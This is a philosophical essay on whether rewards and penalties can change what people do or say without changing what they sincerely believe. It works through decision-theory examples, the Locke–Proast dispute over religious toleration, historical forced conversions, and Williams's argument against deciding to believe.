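# Whether incentives can change what agents do without changing what they sincerely believe

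## What it means to change an action but not a belief

People often use rewards and penalties to influence one another. Employers pay bonuses, courts impose fines, and governments have at times imprisoned people for their opinions. These incentives give people a reason to act or speak in ways they might not otherwise have chosen, but their opinions may not change as well. An official who praises a policy to keep a job may still think the policy foolish, or may come to think well of it after some years.

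One answer, which can be called the separation claim, is that incentives change actions and statements but leave sincere beliefs about the matter intact. John Locke relied on a version of it in arguing against religious persecution. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that merely social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them", a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. The separation claim sounds close to common sense, but it combines several claims, and the main difficulty in assessing it is specifying which one is at issue.

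### Incentives, threats and offers

An incentive is a reward or penalty that someone attaches to an action or statement in order to influence it. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella but not an incentive, because nobody makes it rain to get people to carry umbrellas. The political theorist Ruth Grant uses a narrower definition, described in a review published by the Cato Institute. She defines an incentive as an extrinsic benefit that is neither the natural consequence of an action nor deserved pay for it. It must also be a discrete prompt expected to elicit a particular response, and an offer designed to change a person's choice. Grant's definition excludes penalties, but the broader one includes them because fines and bonuses play much the same role in what follows. In an interview with the Russell Sage Foundation, Grant treats incentives as a form of power, a way for one person to get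 another to do something they otherwise wouldn't.

Threats and offers are both proposals in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other party does a certain thing. Philosophers usually tell them apart by comparison with a baseline, the situation the recipient would normally be in. Suppose a robber proposes to harm a passer-by if she keeps her valuables. She could normally keep them unharmed, so the proposal makes her worse off than the baseline and is a threat. A salesman who proposes to withhold a holiday from a customer unless she pays is making an offer, because she would not normally get a free holiday.

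The test is harder to apply when "normal" has two meanings. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. These disputes matter mainly for whether a choice was free and who is to blame for it. They matter less for whether the chooser's beliefs have changed, at least on the standard model of choice, where threats and offers enter the calculation in the same place.

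### Beliefs, desires, credences and reports

Most English-speaking philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of regarding something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that this requires neither reflection nor special conviction, as when people believe that they have heads. A desire is a different attitude, that of wanting something to be the case. Ordinary explanations of behavior need both. In an example from *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one.

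People with the same belief can therefore behave quite differently. If two people both expect rain, the one who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella and the one who enjoys getting wet will leave it at home. Philosophers since Roderick Chisholm in 1957 have used this point against attempts to define beliefs by outward behavior alone. It also explains much of the separation claim's appeal. If behavior depends on both belief and desire, then changing what an agent stands to gain or lose can change the behavior without changing the belief.

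Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Bets are one standard way to determine this number. If a person thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, she should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open, and her credence that it is open is 0.75. Philosophers have not settled how credence relates to plain belief. Some find it natural to say that a person with a ticket in a fair lottery has a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose but does not believe that it will, because she still treats the question as open.

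A report is what an agent says it believes. Saying something is an action, so a person can lie for money just as they can dig a ditch for money. Accounts of belief usually allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief says that someone who believes something will typically assert it "in conditions favoring sincere expression", and an incentive attached to the statement undermines those conditions. A sincere belief is what the agent takes to be true, which may differ from what it says or acts on because it is rewarded for doing so. An outside observer needs tests of sincerity to tell the two apart.

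### Probabilities and payoffs in the standard model of choice

Decision theorists give this picture a precise form. An agent chooses among acts. What results depends on the act and on the state of the world, which the agent does not control. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and a probability given the act, which theorists often read as the agent's credence. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of

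EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

and the theory recommends the act for which this sum is highest.

Probabilities and utilities are separate inputs to a choice, so a change in one can reverse the choice while the other stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example, though for a different purpose. A walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. If the utilities are 5 for being dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 for being wet and 10 for being dry without an umbrella, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. If the utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4. The walker should now leave the umbrella at home, even though the probability of rain is still 0.6.

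Suppose an engineer must decide whether to sign off on a bridge, and her credence that it is unsafe is 0.3. If she signs, she loses 100 if the bridge is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. If she refuses, she loses 20 in either case, through delay and quarrels with the client. Her employer then offers her a bonus of 15 for signing.

| | Unsafe (0.3) | Safe (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
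| Refuse | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Sign, no bonus | −100 | 0 | −30 |
| Sign, bonus of 15 | −85 | 15 | −15 |

Without the bonus she refuses, because refusing has a value of −20 and signing has an expected value of −30. The bonus raises the expected value of signing to −15, so she signs. Her credence that the bridge is unsafe is 0.3 in both cases. She would also have signed if the employer had instead fined her 15 for refusing, because that would have lowered the value of refusing to −35.

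More generally, if her credence that the bridge is unsafe is p and the bonus is b, she signs when b − 100p is greater than −20, that is, when p is less than (20 + b)/100. Without a bonus the threshold is 0.2, so she doesn't sign at a credence of 0.3. A bonus of 15 raises the threshold to 0.35, so she signs with the same credence. Her employer could instead have persuaded her to sign without a bonus, for example with a new inspection that lowered her credence to 0.1. An onlooker who knows the payoffs and sees only the signature can infer only that her credence is below the threshold.

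The model shows that an action can change while a credence does not, and it describes what that would consist in. It does not prove the separation claim, because the example assumed that the probability stayed at 0.3. The theory also allows a bonus to change the probabilities. The engineer might wonder why anyone would pay 15 for a signature on a sound bridge, or might start to interpret the load tests more favorably. Only observation can show how often people change their actions but not their beliefs, as the engineer does in the example. Expected utility theory is an unreliable guide to this, since it makes wrong predictions about many real decisions.

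### Beliefs about the incentive itself

One qualification is that an incentive's effect depends on whether the agent expects it to be carried out. Nozick's 1969 analysis of coercion includes the condition that the threat be credible to the person who receives it. A bluff works if the target believes it, and a sincere intention to punish has no effect on someone who never hears of it. Similarly, if the engineer has credence q that her employer will pay the bonus, it is worth 15q to her. She signs only if 15q is more than 10, the difference between −30 and −20, so she must think payment more than two-thirds likely.

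So an incentive that works always changes at least one belief, the belief about what will follow from the action. The separation claim concerns beliefs about the matter itself, such as whether the bridge is safe, the policy is wise, or the doctrine is true. The literal claim that incentives never change beliefs is false, and nobody seems to have meant it.

Sometimes a belief is about the incentive itself. When a city starts fining drivers for speeding on a certain road, drivers come to believe that speeding there is expensive. The fines change that belief by making it true and giving drivers evidence of it. Nobody has to believe anything against their own judgment, so such cases don't threaten the separation claim in the form that matters.

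### Treating something as true for a purpose

Philosophers use the term "acceptance" for an attitude that goes beyond saying something but does not require believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen defined it as a policy of using a proposition as a premise when settling a particular question of action or thought, even if the proposition does not feel true. *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* (Engel, 1998) takes from Cohen the example of an attorney who believes her client is guilty but accepts, for the purposes of the trial, that the client is innocent. She reasons from the client's innocence, looks for what would follow from it and builds a case on it.

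In another example, from Michael Bratman, a person wants to build a house and has a range of estimates from subcontractors. To decide whether she can afford to start, she takes the highest estimate as the cost. She does not believe the house will cost that much, and she would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual figure. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept in one setting what one would not accept in another, and that this is neither mere supposition nor mere pretence. A person can also believe something without accepting it in a particular setting. For example, someone may believe that a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be serious, not take its stability for granted before checking it.

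Engel distinguishes belief from acceptance. Belief is involuntary, aims at truth, responds to evidence, comes in degrees, and does not vary with the setting. Acceptance is voluntary, aims at usefulness, need not follow the evidence, is all or nothing, and can lapse when the setting changes. Engel gives the example of someone at a conference who accepts, without believing, that the speaker is not boring, and so represses their yawns.

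Incentives can lead people to accept a claim, meaning to act and reason as if it were true, without believing it. Attorneys do this for a fee. The engineer who signed for a bonus may go on to schedule the opening, plan the traffic and answer letters as if the bridge were safe, and anyone watching her at work would conclude that the bonus had convinced her. If she then avoids the bridge when driving her own children, it probably had not. Much of what looks like belief for pay may be acceptance for pay, and evidence that incentives change how people reason within a task does not yet show that they change what people believe outside it.

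### Three versions of the separation claim

Someone who says that incentives cannot touch belief may have any of three things in mind, and they differ in what would refute them.

On the conceptual version, it is part of what "belief" means that no incentive could change one. A state that somebody took up for payment would be something else, such as pretence or acceptance. The support for this comes from philosophers who hold that nobody can believe at will. Bernard Williams argued that a belief aims at truth, and Engel agrees with Williams that "deciding to believe" is a sort of contradiction in terms. Engel could not believe that his trousers were on fire, he writes, even for a large amount of money. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, likewise argues that believing at will is impossible, although she thinks people exercise two robust forms of agency over their beliefs. (She says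 the same of intentions, which suggests that belief may be less special in this respect than it seems.)

Without some restriction, though, the conceptual version looks too strong. Engel allows that people can produce a belief by manipulating its causes, for instance with drugs or hypnosis. If someone paid a man to undergo hypnosis and it worked, the payment would have changed his belief in any ordinary sense. The arguments about believing at will support a narrower thesis about how the change could happen.

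That thesis is the direct version, which says that nobody comes to believe something simply because believing it is rewarded. One can hold it as a point about the concept of belief or as a fact about human psychology, like the fact that people cannot blush on command. Either way, an incentive can still change beliefs indirectly, by changing what people attend to, read, do or remember. Suppose the engineer, with the bonus in mind, rereads the favorable load tests and never gets round to the others, and her credence that the bridge is unsafe falls to 0.15. This is consistent with the direct version, because she changed her belief in response to evidence, even though the bonus determined which evidence she looked at.

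On the practical version, incentives do not change beliefs about the matter by either route, or do not change them enough to matter. This does not follow from the direct version, as the engineer's selective reading shows. The practical version might also still be roughly true if the direct version were false, because believing for pay could be possible but very rare. Employers and legislators have most reason to care about the practical version, which is a matter of degree. A drift in the engineer's credence from 0.3 to 0.28 makes little difference, but a drift to 0.19 takes it below the original threshold of 0.2, so she would now sign without any bonus.

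A single coherent example, even an imaginary one, would refute the conceptual version. Refuting the direct version requires a real case of someone who believed something because they were rewarded for believing it. Refuting the practical version requires measurements of how far beliefs move, in how many people, and under what kind of incentive. Many arguments about the subject go wrong because they judge one version by evidence that bears on another. For example, laboratory findings that payment shifts opinions by affecting attention do not refute Williams. His argument, in turn, does not guarantee that a well-paid expert's judgment is sound.

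### What would have to survive

Whether a belief has survived an incentive depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a resident of Moscow in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but keeps the opinion private. If we extend the case so that he applauds at every meeting for forty years, it is unclear whether he still believes at the end that the purges were wrong.

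Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, which plays the right part in one's thinking. In a popular version of the view, these representations are sentences in a "language of thought", stored somewhat as a computer stores data. The Muscovite's belief can therefore stay in storage through a lifetime of contrary action, even if his circumstances keep him from ever drawing on it in public. But most representationalists count a representation as a belief only if it is available for use in reasoning. If after forty years the thought no longer came to mind when it was relevant and no longer affected his private conclusions or plans, they too would have to ask whether it was still a belief or only a trace of one.

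Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of tendencies to act and react, whatever internal mechanism produces them. Older forms of the view stressed outward behavior, such as assenting when asked and relying on the proposition in one's plans, and the silent Muscovite was a standard objection to them. One reply is that his dispositions are conditional, since he would speak up if the political climate changed. More recent dispositionalists favor a second reply, which counts private responses as well. He condemns the purges in inner speech and feels disapproval when he reads the newspaper. On this view, these tendencies are as much a part of his belief as any public statement would be.

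On this account the belief lasts as long as enough of the pattern lasts, though no exact point marks how much is enough. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares believing to having a personality trait, which a person can match closely, loosely or somewhere in between. His example is gradually forgetting a name. At first a person can recall it, later they can only pick it out from a list, and eventually they can't do even that, but the belief doesn't disappear at any particular moment. Years of paid or frightened conformity might wear away a conviction just as gradually. Schwitzgebel also thinks that really believing something requires living accordingly as well as being ready to say it. That requirement is awkward for the Muscovite's case unless one considers how he would live without the threat, and after forty years even he may not know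 that.

On a related view, the interpretationism of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behavior. Sometimes two incompatible interpretations do this equally well, and then there may be no fact about which is correct. A frightened dissenter and a contented loyalist could behave alike for decades. If a man applauds under threat, an interpreter who knows about the threat can explain the applause by either fear or loyalty. If nothing the man is disposed to do would favor one explanation, it is hard to see what an interpretationist could mean by saying that he still held his old belief.

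Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, criticizes representationalists for mistaking a simplified picture of the mind for its actual structure, while Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject his dispositionalist alternative. For short-lived incentives, the choice between the two views makes little difference. The engineer who signs off on one bridge for a bonus still worries about it that evening, would still tell a friend that the odds of trouble are about three in ten, and still has whatever representation underlies the worry, so her belief has survived on every account. The accounts differ when an incentive has been in place so long that the agent no longer has occasion to think, feel or plan in the old way. A representationalist can say that the belief may be intact but unused, whereas for a dispositionalist,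 a change in that many habits of thought and feeling is already a change of belief, even if no argument or evidence caused it.

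## Locke and Proast on whether force can produce belief

The Muscovite of 1937 hid a political opinion, but in seventeenth-century Europe the opinion people had to hide was more often religious. English magistrates fined and imprisoned Protestants who worshipped outside the national church, and hundreds of Quakers died in jail. John Locke was in Holland when he wrote his case against such laws in 1685, just after Louis XIV revoked the edict that had given French Protestants some toleration. It was published in 1689, and within a year Jonas Proast, an Oxford high churchman, had answered it. Locke wrote three more letters in reply, the last unfinished. Mark Goldie, who edited Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), notes that some modern interpreters think Locke never answered Proast convincingly.

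Locke and Proast both thought that force cannot by itself convince anyone of anything, and their long quarrel was about what follows from that.

### Locke's argument of 1689

Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* confines the civil magistrate, meaning whoever holds political power, to protecting people's lives, liberty, health and possessions. One of its arguments for this limit rests on the nature of belief:

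1. True religion, the kind that saves, consists in "the inward and full persuasion of the mind". Someone who professes a creed without believing it only adds hypocrisy to his other sins.
2. The magistrate's power consists only in outward force.
3. The understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force".
4. So the magistrate's power cannot produce the religion that saves, and the care of souls does not belong to him.

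One objection to the second premise is that magistrates can also teach and argue. Locke granted this, but replied that anyone may do the same. The power to make laws sets magistrates apart, and laws without penalties have no force.

The third premise is the separation claim applied to religion. Locke wrote that confiscation, prison and torture cannot change people's inward judgment, and that "it is only light and evidence that can work a change in men's opinions". He gave almost no argument for this in the *Letter*. Curley (2022), in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, argues on his behalf that people cannot decide what to believe, and that commands and penalties can influence only what people can decide to do. In an earlier, unpublished essay, which Curley quotes, Locke had appealed to experience instead. He claimed that persecution had hardly ever eliminated an opinion except by killing everyone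 who held it, and he asked readers whether violence had ever swayed their own opinions.

The third premise does not fully support the conclusion. It states the direct version of the separation claim, that nobody comes to believe a creed simply because of a fine. To show that fines are useless for saving souls, Locke needs something closer to the practical version, that fines do not lead to belief by any other route either.

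The *Letter* has two further arguments that do not depend on the psychology of belief. Locke held that neither God nor the consent of the people had given magistrates authority over religion. He also held that, even if penalties could change minds, they would save few souls, because princes disagree about religion and would drive most of their subjects into error. *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration* (*Locke Studies*, 2022) labels the three arguments "impossible, impermissible, and inadvisable" and points out that Locke defined true religion as a state of mind. A ruler who wanted only attendance and correct ritual would have no reason to worry about the third premise.

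### Proast's indirect force

Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), accepted that there is one true religion, that nobody is saved by it without believing it, and that reason and argument are the proper means of producing belief. He also repeated Locke's third premise as something everybody knows, but he denied that force is therefore useless. He argued that force cannot convince "by its own proper Efficacy", but can bring people to consider arguments that they would otherwise ignore through carelessness or reject unheard through prejudice. This is the indirect route, by which force does some service "indirectly and at a distance".

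Proast supported this with an account of why people need pushing, much of which resembles modern descriptions of motivated belief. In his view, most people take up a religion because of their upbringing, their admiration for certain people or their worldly interests, and whatever kept them from examining it at first still does. They come to love it because it is theirs, as parents dote on their children. If someone challenges them, they look up how their own side's champions answer the other side, which makes them more confident and leaves them thinking they have looked into the question. They then grow angry at anyone who suggests a fair examination. Such people are deaf to persuasion, so Proast thought the only human remedy left was "to lay Thorns and Briars" in their way, in the hope that discomfort would make them stop and ask whether their religion was worth the trouble.

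Proast also limited how severe the force could be. He agreed with Locke that burning, maiming, starving and ruining people is no way to save them, partly because it has the opposite effect. The victims conclude that a religion spread by such means must be false and refuse to look into it. Onlookers tend to think better of the victims' religion, since people would hardly suffer so much for something they did not believe. Proast thought the right amount of force was whatever would ordinarily get people of common discretion, who are not desperately obstinate, to weigh the matter impartially, but he declined to say how much that was. He thought such penalties were too mild to tempt anyone who cared about salvation into professing a religion he did not believe.

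### Penalties that conformity will satisfy

In *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), written anonymously and in the guise of a third party, Locke hardly contests Proast's psychological point. He answers the claim that force may do some indirect service with "I grant it: Make your best of it", and denies ever having said otherwise. He objects that an occasional good effect does not make an act lawful. Running a man through with a sword has been known to save his life by opening a hidden abscess, but nobody would call it surgery. This objection concerns the magistrate's rights and does not refute Proast's account of belief.

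Locke's better reply is that the penalties rewarded outward conformity rather than conviction. English law punished people for staying out of the national church and stopped punishing them when they joined. Locke asked whether anyone examined dissenters who conformed to see if they did so because they believed. People took the sacrament to keep their posts or to get a licence to sell ale. The law also punished dissenters who had thought hard about religion and left alone conformists who had never thought about it. Locke compared this to a law punishing all stammerers, which could not have the sole purpose of stopping them from swearing. He suspected that the national church had more than its share of people who had never thought about religion, since those who do not care about it go where the advantages are.

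Locke returned to the point in his third letter, of 1692. He reported that he had asked people of every rank about the laws against dissent, and that many had never imagined the laws were meant to make anyone study religion. They thought the laws were meant to make people conform. His survey was informal and he had a stake in the answer, but the statutes support his account, because they required attendance, not study. Locke added that being present at a lecture on mathematics is very different from studying mathematics.

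A small calculation in the style of the engineer's bonus shows how narrow Proast's target was. Suppose a dissenter faces a fine F for staying away from church. Examining the arguments would cost him E in time and trouble, and he thinks there is a probability p that they would convince him. Conforming without belief would cost him H, in shame and fear for his soul. Examination pays only if it might release him from the fine, so he prefers it to staying put when pF is greater than E. He prefers paying the fine to lying when F is less than H. Proast's fine must therefore satisfy

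E/p < F < H

Suppose E is 2 and H is 30. A dissenter who puts p at 0.25 will examine the arguments if the fine is between 8 and 30. One who puts p at 0.05 would need a fine above 40, but he would rather conform insincerely at a cost of 30, so no fine will make him examine them. The method therefore works worst on the people Proast most wanted to reach, those who are surest that the other side has nothing to say. Proast did not assume that people calculate this way, and a fine might startle someone into reflection whatever he expected to find. Still, the calculation fits Locke's complaint that penalizing dissent is an odd way to get people to consider arguments.

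A penalty for failing to consider the arguments would be better aimed, because the dissenter would then examine them whenever F was greater than E, no matter how unlikely he thought they were to convince him. Locke invited Proast to propose such a law and predicted that nobody could enforce it. No court can tell whether someone has considered a question impartially, or how much considering is enough. To compare Protestant and Catholic doctrine thoroughly, a ploughman would have to leave his fields and learn Greek and Latin. If "enough" means until the person agrees, punishing a man until he considers the arguments for going to Mass is the same as punishing him until he goes.

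Proast's limit on severity also failed in practice. In his third letter, Locke goes through the Elizabethan laws that established the national religion. The penalty for missing church began at a shilling a Sunday. When that did not work, Parliament raised it to £20 a month, then allowed the seizure of all a person's goods and two-thirds of his land, and by 1593 had provided for prison, exile and, for those who refused to leave or who came back, death. Proast's rule would not have stopped this, since it sets the penalty at whatever proves sufficient. Proast himself said that "all coactive Power resolves at last into the Sword", because someone who refuses to submit to a small penalty must eventually face a larger one.

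### Force on the side of error

Proast thought that his method favored the truth. He wrote that the magistrate's power was for bringing people to the true religion, not merely to the magistrate's own. If a magistrate with a false religion used this power, Proast thought, his subjects would examine the dispute, find that the magistrate was wrong, and understand the truth better, though they would suffer some tolerable inconvenience.

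Locke thought that forcing people to listen to official teachers would lead far more of them into error than out of it. Every magistrate takes his own religion to be the true one, so the argument for enforcing the Anglican liturgy in England also supports enforcing the Mass in France. By Locke's reckoning, hardly one ruler in a hundred had the true religion, and most people cannot resist the arguments of learned men trained in controversy. Even scholars could be argued into error. The *Second Letter* mentions two learned brothers named Reynolds, one Protestant and one Catholic, who exchanged papers on their differences and converted each other, so at least one of them must have reasoned his way into a mistake.

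This may be Locke's strongest argument against Proast, but making it means giving up the practical version of the separation claim. If penalties could not lead to changes of belief, a French king's penalties would produce hypocrites and leave everyone's actual religion unchanged. Locke now feared that they would produce sincere Catholics. He had moved from arguing that force cannot change belief to arguing that it changes belief whether or not the new belief is true.

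Proast also wanted penalties to balance the weight of prejudice, so that people would judge fairly. Locke answered that threatening a man with punishment for one conclusion and offering him hope of promotion for the other no more makes him impartial than bribes and threats make a judge upright. He also argued that force cannot single out a person's prejudices and leave the truths, since the person cannot tell them apart. A Muslim who treats the Quran's authority as beyond question is in the same position as a Christian who has never examined the authority of the Bible. Locke seems right about penalties that end when the person reaches the approved conclusion. He is less clearly right about incentives to look at the evidence that pay the same whatever the person concludes, which some modern experimenters have offered. Proast described his penalties as if they did not depend on the person's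 conclusion, but the English laws he was defending penalized people until they conformed.

### Waldron's censor and other readings of Locke

Waldron (1988) started the modern debate by asking, in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, whether Locke's case would give a would-be persecutor today any reason to stop. He judged the case "inadequate and unconvincing". According to a review of Jolley's *Toleration and Understanding in Locke*, Waldron took the futility of coercion to be the crux of Locke's defense, accepted Proast's objection to it, and concluded that the argument was fatally flawed. Proast's objection was that even though coercion cannot install a belief, it can put people in circumstances where they are likely to acquire one.

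Curley agrees and lists things people can choose to do that may lead to belief: going to church regularly, reading some books and avoiding others, and keeping company with believers. Because these are choices, a government can command them and punish those who disobey. The Oxford University Press blog compares this to Pascal's advice that people who want faith should go to Mass and mix with the faithful. Curley admits that none of these methods is reliable, because a ban can make a book more attractive and sermons may produce boredom or laughter.

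Control of books and teaching goes further than Proast's proposal in one respect. He wanted to force people to hear more arguments than they would choose to, while a censor makes sure they hear fewer. The censor can also penalize only printers, booksellers and schoolmasters. Their readers and pupils then face no incentive, and may respond sensibly to the evidence that reaches them. Locke's third premise does not apply here, because nobody has tried to compel the reader's understanding. The threat changes what the printer does, which in turn changes what other people believe.

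Several scholars have replied that Waldron refuted an argument that was not Locke's main one. Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, reads the *Letter* as mainly an argument about sincerity, in which religious coercion is irrational because it cannot give people the right intentions, and worship without them is worth nothing. Bou-Habib thinks the argument also counts against governments that try to make people morally virtuous, if virtue depends on intention.

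This reading fits the text well, especially the passages on hypocrisy, and it explains why a church full of conformists would not have impressed Locke. But it may not defeat Proast, who had already argued that a religion someone embraces after being driven to consider it is no less acceptable to God for that, just as obedience is no less acceptable when God has driven people to it by affliction. A man who first goes to church to avoid a fine may come to worship there for its own sake. Intentions, like beliefs, seem open to indirect influence, and this is compatible with Hieronymi's point that nobody can adopt either at will. The sincerity argument succeeds against people who would be satisfied with worship out of fear, but it does not show that such worship never becomes sincere.

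*Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015) offers another reading, in which Locke's case rests on how victims react to persecution rather than on the sharp division between the will and the understanding that critics have attributed to him. Persecution makes its victims distrustful and hostile, so they become less likely to adopt the persecutor's religion. Locke's reply to Proast gives this reading good support. Proast had conceded that cruelty turns people against a religion before they have heard its case, and Locke extended the concession to mild penalties. He argued that any punishment for something that is no fault will seem severe to the sufferer, and so will have the same effect.

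On this reading, Locke was making an empirical prediction. The prediction is plausible for people who know they are being punished and resent the punisher. It is much less plausible for people whose reading is censored, who may not know what they are missing, or for children who grow up with the official teaching and have no older loyalty to defend.

Some scholars also think the search for one central argument is a mistake. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, holds that Waldron and Bou-Habib both misread the *Letter*. *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* accepts that the claims about belief and intention are prominent in Locke but suggests that they play only a supporting role in his theory. Locke himself similarly complained that Proast had treated a single beam as the only one holding up the house, when others would support it if that one were gone. This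 is a reasonable defense of toleration, since a magistrate might have no right to use force even if it worked, but it does not defend the claim that force cannot produce belief.

### Augustine's Donatists and the Spanish converts

Proast's argument had a precedent in Augustine. In the early fifth century the Roman authorities renewed and tightened their laws against the Donatists, a Christian group in North Africa that had broken with the Catholic Church. Augustine, a bishop there, at first opposed compulsion because he feared it would turn open heretics into false Catholics. In a letter that Curley quotes, he says that events changed his mind. His own city had been entirely Donatist until fear of the imperial laws made it Catholic, and he wrote that its people now detested their old position so much that nobody would believe they had ever held it. He went on to defend coercion as an act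 of love, arguing that a brief earthly penalty is small beside eternal punishment. He cited Luke's Gospel, where the host of a feast tells his servant to "compel them to come in".

Augustine's report deserves some weight because it went against his earlier opinion. But he was a bishop describing the success of a policy he had come to support. People who had converted out of fear of the law also had a strong reason to tell him they hated their former errors, so he would have had trouble distinguishing a town that had sincerely converted from one that was pretending.

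Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in Holland, attacked the use of that verse in a 1686 book, written at almost exactly the same time as Locke's work. Bayle argued that people are bound to follow their conscience even when it is mistaken. On that view, forcing a dissenter to worship against his conscience makes him do wrong, even if his beliefs later change. The case against coercion therefore need not depend on whether force can change beliefs. Galenkamp (2012) describes a common contrast between a radical Bayle and a moderate Locke, but finds merits and shortcomings in both.

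Curley's main evidence against Locke comes from Spain. In the summer of 1391 mobs attacked Jewish communities across the country, killed many people and forced survivors to accept baptism. The founders of the Inquisition, some ninety years later, doubted that these conversions were sincere, as did older historians of the Inquisition. The historian Benzion Netanyahu accepts that most of the converts may have remained secretly faithful to Judaism in the first years, but argues that by the middle of the fifteenth century most converts and their descendants were deliberately assimilating and raising their children as Christians. By 1481, on his account, the secret Jews were a small minority. Curley thinks nobody can know the exact proportions, but he considers it undeniable that within a few generations a substantial share of the converts were genuine Christians.

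That is enough to refute the idea that force cannot change what a population believes, and a patient ruler may want nothing more. It is weaker evidence about individuals. Netanyahu's account is consistent with many of those who faced the mobs keeping their beliefs for years, and with much of the later change coming through children who never held Jewish beliefs. Everything he says about 1481 could be true even if no adult convert of 1391 ever sincerely changed his mind.

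### Which version survives

The direct version survives the dispute, mainly because neither side attacked it. Proast accepted that force has no power of its own to convince, and in the calculation above the fine never makes the dissenter think the creed more likely to be true. Their agreement does not prove it, and Locke's appeal to the nature of the understanding is more an assertion than an argument. The conceptual version, on which no incentive could ever change a belief, fails because Proast described a coherent way for an incentive to do so, and Locke granted that this might happen.

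The practical version of Locke's argument fails as a general rule, but part of it is worth keeping. A penalty that falls on a visible act and ends when the act changes gives people a reason to change what they do but little reason to examine anything. The English laws against dissent largely worked this way, and Locke was probably right that they produced more churchgoers than converts, at least among the adults who first had to obey them. He had much less reason to be confident about laws that affect what people read, what their teachers may say and whom they live among. A persecutor who had read Proast carefully would choose laws of that kind.

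## Whether anyone can believe something because it pays

Locke and Proast agreed that force cannot convince anyone by itself, but neither argued for this at length. Later philosophers have looked for an argument, often starting from a case with an enormous incentive and an absurd belief. In 1988 William Alston imagined an offer of $500 million for believing that the United States is still a British colony. He supposed that the recipient cares far more about the money than about being right, and thought they still could not form the belief. They could say that the country is a colony, sign a statement saying so and fly a British flag, but none of this would earn the money.

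Offering someone a reward for believing something tests whether they have direct control over their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) describes direct control as the ability to bring something about "just like that", without having to do anything else, the way most people can picture a pine tree. Indirect control works through other actions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, a person with no musical training has only indirect control over playing a melody on the violin, presumably because they would have to take lessons first.

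It is less clear what the failure proves. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of notes for a Harvard course, classes Alston's argument as one about a contingent fact, meaning that people happen to lack this power but might have had it. The notes also distinguish several views about what people can choose to believe. Alston's example refutes the most extreme view, that people can believe anything at any time. It also counts against the view that people can choose a belief whenever the benefits are decisive, since $500 million ought to be decisive for someone who mainly wants money. But it does not count against the more modest view that people can choose when the evidence leaves a question open, because the evidence settles whether America is independent.

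### Williams on deciding to believe

The best-known argument that the failure is conceptual comes from "Deciding to Believe", an essay in Williams's *Problems of the Self* (1973). Williams thought that the will is connected to belief because people can decide whether to say what they believe. He imagined a machine that gathers information, draws inferences and prints the results. He argued that its states would fall short of beliefs because it could print something else only by breaking down, never by lying. On this view, a creature has beliefs in the full sense only if it can say one thing while thinking another. The gap between belief and report is then part of having beliefs, and not just a human failing that can be exploited with incentives.

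Williams denied that people can decide what to believe as they decide what to say. He read David Hume as treating this inability as a brute fact, like most people's inability to blush at will. Williams agreed about blushing, since someone might be able to blush in the way that others hold their breath. He thought belief was different, for roughly these reasons:

1. Beliefs aim at truth. To believe something is to take it to represent how things are.
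2. A person who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire them whether they were true or not, and would know this.
3. Afterwards, in full consciousness, she could not both regard a state as her belief and know that she had acquired it at will.
4. So every time she used the ability, she would have to think that she had not.
5. A person who can do something at will must know that she can, and nobody could know this about an ability whose every use she had to deny.

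Suppose the engineer's employer had offered the bonus for believing that the bridge is safe, rather than for signing. She wakes up convinced that it is safe, but remembers deciding to believe it. She can see that her conviction isn't based on evidence about the bridge, so she has good reason to return to her earlier credence of 0.3 that it is unsafe.

The main objection comes from Jonathan Bennett, who agreed with Williams's conclusion but found a counterexample to his argument. Bennett described a community called Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something because it would be good to believe it. They can do this only with claims for which they already see some evidence, and they always forget having done it. If a friend later tells a Credamite that he willed himself into a belief, he either rejects the story or loses the belief. But he knows that he and other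 Credamites do this from time to time, so he knows he has the ability, even though he can never identify a current belief as one he acquired that way.

The example refutes step 5. The Harvard notes make a similar point with forgetting, since people know that they forget things but cannot name anything they have currently forgotten. The comparison is imperfect because people do not forget on purpose. Step 2 is also doubtful, because someone who could choose her beliefs only when the evidence was evenly balanced could not believe things regardless of their truth.

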